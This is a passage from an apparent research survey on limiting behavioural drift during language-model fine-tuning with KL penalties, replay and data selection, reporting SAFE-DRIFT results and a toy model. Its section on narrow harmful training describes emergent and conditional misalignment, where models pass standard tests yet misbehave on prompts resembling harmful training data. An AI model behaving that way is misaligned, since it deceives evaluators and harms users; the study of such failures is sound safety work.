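On held-out transcripts, the divergence before the question about the edit was 0.03 nats. The researchers compare this to the effect of storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. The model also kept its ability to reason at length before answering, which training without the penalty had weakened. Its predictions did not become more accurate.

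If the run used the full dataset of about 37,000 examples, the penalty covered only about 370 conversations. A kind of request that makes up one in 1,000 conversations would have a 69% chance of not appearing in any of them. The low divergence on new transcripts therefore suggests that the protection extended well beyond the conversations the penalty covered.

The paper does not report the divergence without the penalty for comparison, or say where the held-out transcripts came from. The 0.03 nats appears to be an average per token. At that rate, a 500-token response would have a total divergence of 15 nats, far too much for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything about whole responses. The preserved reasoning ability is more direct evidence that behaviour survived.

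The task was also favourable because the new behaviour appears only after a distinctive kind of question, so it interferes little with ordinary conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore add this training as the last step of post-training without changing how the model behaves for users.

### Penalties, replay and choosing the training data

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use reference data, which consists of examples where the model's behaviour should stay the same. Developers can compute a KL penalty on this data, replay it, or use it to choose training examples that disturb that behaviour as little as possible.

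SAFE-DRIFT takes the third approach. It estimates how training on each candidate example would affect the new task and the outputs on the reference data, using the same Fisher approximation that underlies Continual Policy Optimization. Suppose two directions of parameter change help the new task equally, but one causes 25 times as much divergence for a change of the same size. The update with the least divergence for a given benefit moves 25 times as far in the direction that causes less divergence. SAFE-DRIFT selects examples whose combined update is close to this one, limits the size of the combined update, and then runs ordinary SFT on the selected examples.

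In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant on medical exam questions. The reference data tested social bias and truthfulness. Among other ways of selecting training examples, DSIR uses word patterns, LESS uses expected benefit to the new task, and Prismatic uses variety. The researchers added the KL penalty to LESS and Prismatic and chose its strength using validation data.

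| Selection method | KL penalty weight | Change in medical accuracy (points) | Change in reference score (points) | KL on held-out reference data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | None | +3.6 | −8.1 | 4.21 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | None | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |
| LESS | 0.1 | +2.1 | +0.7 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic | 1 | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.53 |

The model with the lowest KL also had the best reference score. Both penalised models avoided the losses under the other two methods, and the differences in medical accuracy were small compared with the variation between runs. For LESS and Prismatic, a stronger penalty generally meant lower divergence on held-out reference data, with rank correlations of about −0.9 or stronger. This is good evidence that the penalty's effect extends to new prompts of the same kind.

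Replay had the opposite effect on divergence in a programming experiment where the reference data were sentences with stereotyped or anti-stereotyped endings. When Jung and colleagues raised the replayed share from 10% to 20%, the held-out KL rose for all three selection methods, including from 0.019 to 0.022 nats for DSIR. A separate comparison in the paper gives 0.011 nats for DSIR without replay.

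The difference between the two targets may explain this. The reference sentences had equal numbers of each ending, while the original model preferred the stereotyped ending on about 65% of prompts. Training on these sentences moves the model away from that preference, so some of the extra divergence could be an improvement.

A third experiment showed more clearly that divergence and retained ability are different things. The researchers trained a model on empathetic conversations and used school mathematics as the reference data. Mathematics scores rose under every selection method. DSIR had the lowest KL, at 0.32 nats, and gained 6.5 points in mathematics. SAFE-DRIFT had the highest KL, at 0.39 nats, and gained 8.4 points. No KL penalty was active in these runs, because validation had selected a weight of zero for the methods that could use one, so the result does not show that a penalty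 would have failed. It does show that the model with the lowest KL may not be the best one, because KL counts improvements as drift too.

### Keeping harmful training narrow

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty on data from outside the harmful domain. The model learned the harmful behaviour within the harmful domain without becoming broadly misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues call this defence fragile because the broad misalignment returned after minimal training without the penalty.

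A toy model shows how this can happen. Let the log-odds of a harmful answer be −4 + 2s + m on medical questions and −4 + 2s on general ones. The parameter s affects both kinds of question, and m affects only medical ones. Both parameters start at zero, so the initial probability of a harmful answer is 1.8% on either kind of question.

Suppose a strong penalty on general questions holds s at zero. Training on harmful medical advice can then raise m to 6, which makes harmful medical answers 88% likely and leaves general answers unchanged. The penalty keeps the model away from the broad solution, but that solution is still the easier one to move towards. If the developer removes the penalty and continues training, each gradient step moves s twice as far as m. By the time the probability of a harmful medical answer reaches 98%, the probability of a harmful general answer has risen from 1.8% to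 8.3%.

A developer who relies on this protection therefore has to keep the penalty in place during later training on similar data, and cannot enforce this once someone else has the weights. But how quickly models relapse may vary with the data. After adjusting for response length, *An Emergent Mirage* found that models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. It found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the change.

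### Choosing the anchor prompts

No finite set of prompts covers every use of a language model. For a prompt that never occurs in A, the ratio in the change-of-measure bound is infinite, just as it was for prompts missing from D. Protection on that prompt still depends on how the network generalises. Jung and colleagues likewise warn that their method may understate the real drift if the reference data leaves out a behaviour that matters.

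The hardest prompts to decide whether to include are those close to the new task. Suppose a developer wants a new style of answer to medical questions. Adding questions about sick pets to the anchor prompts might hold back the new style on human medicine, but omitting them leaves the model's answers about pets unprotected. Conditional misalignment, where models pass standard tests but misbehave on prompts that resemble the harmful training data, poses the same difficulty. Those are the prompts a developer is most likely to exclude from the anchor prompts, because a penalty on them would interfere with the task.

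Including a behaviour in the reference data does not guarantee that it is protected either. Jung and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with different combinations of benchmarks as reference data for SAFE-DRIFT. Scores on the truthfulness benchmark fell by 9 to 11 points every time, and they fell least when the reference data left that benchmark out. The held-out KL was above 5 nats in every case, so choosing the training data had constrained the model only loosely. A penalty during training might have done better, as it did in the table above.

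### Faults in the reference model

A wider penalty also preserves the reference model's faults on more prompts, including overconfidence and any loss of variety during SFT.

InstructGPT shows how a pull towards older behaviour can undo an improvement. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 52%, but only to 29% when pretraining text was mixed in. The difference was smaller for the largest model, which scored 75% without pretraining text and 69% with it. Mixing in pretraining text is replay, not a KL penalty, but a strong KL penalty towards GPT-3 on the same text would have a similar target.

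Developers can reduce this problem by first checking the reference model's answers on the anchor data. They can penalise divergence on the prompts it answers well, and for the rest either train on corrected examples or leave the prompts out. This requires knowing which answers are bad, so it works better for mathematics than for open-ended advice.

Internal representations need a separate check no matter how wide the set of prompts is, because no anchor prompt could reveal a change like the rotation described earlier.
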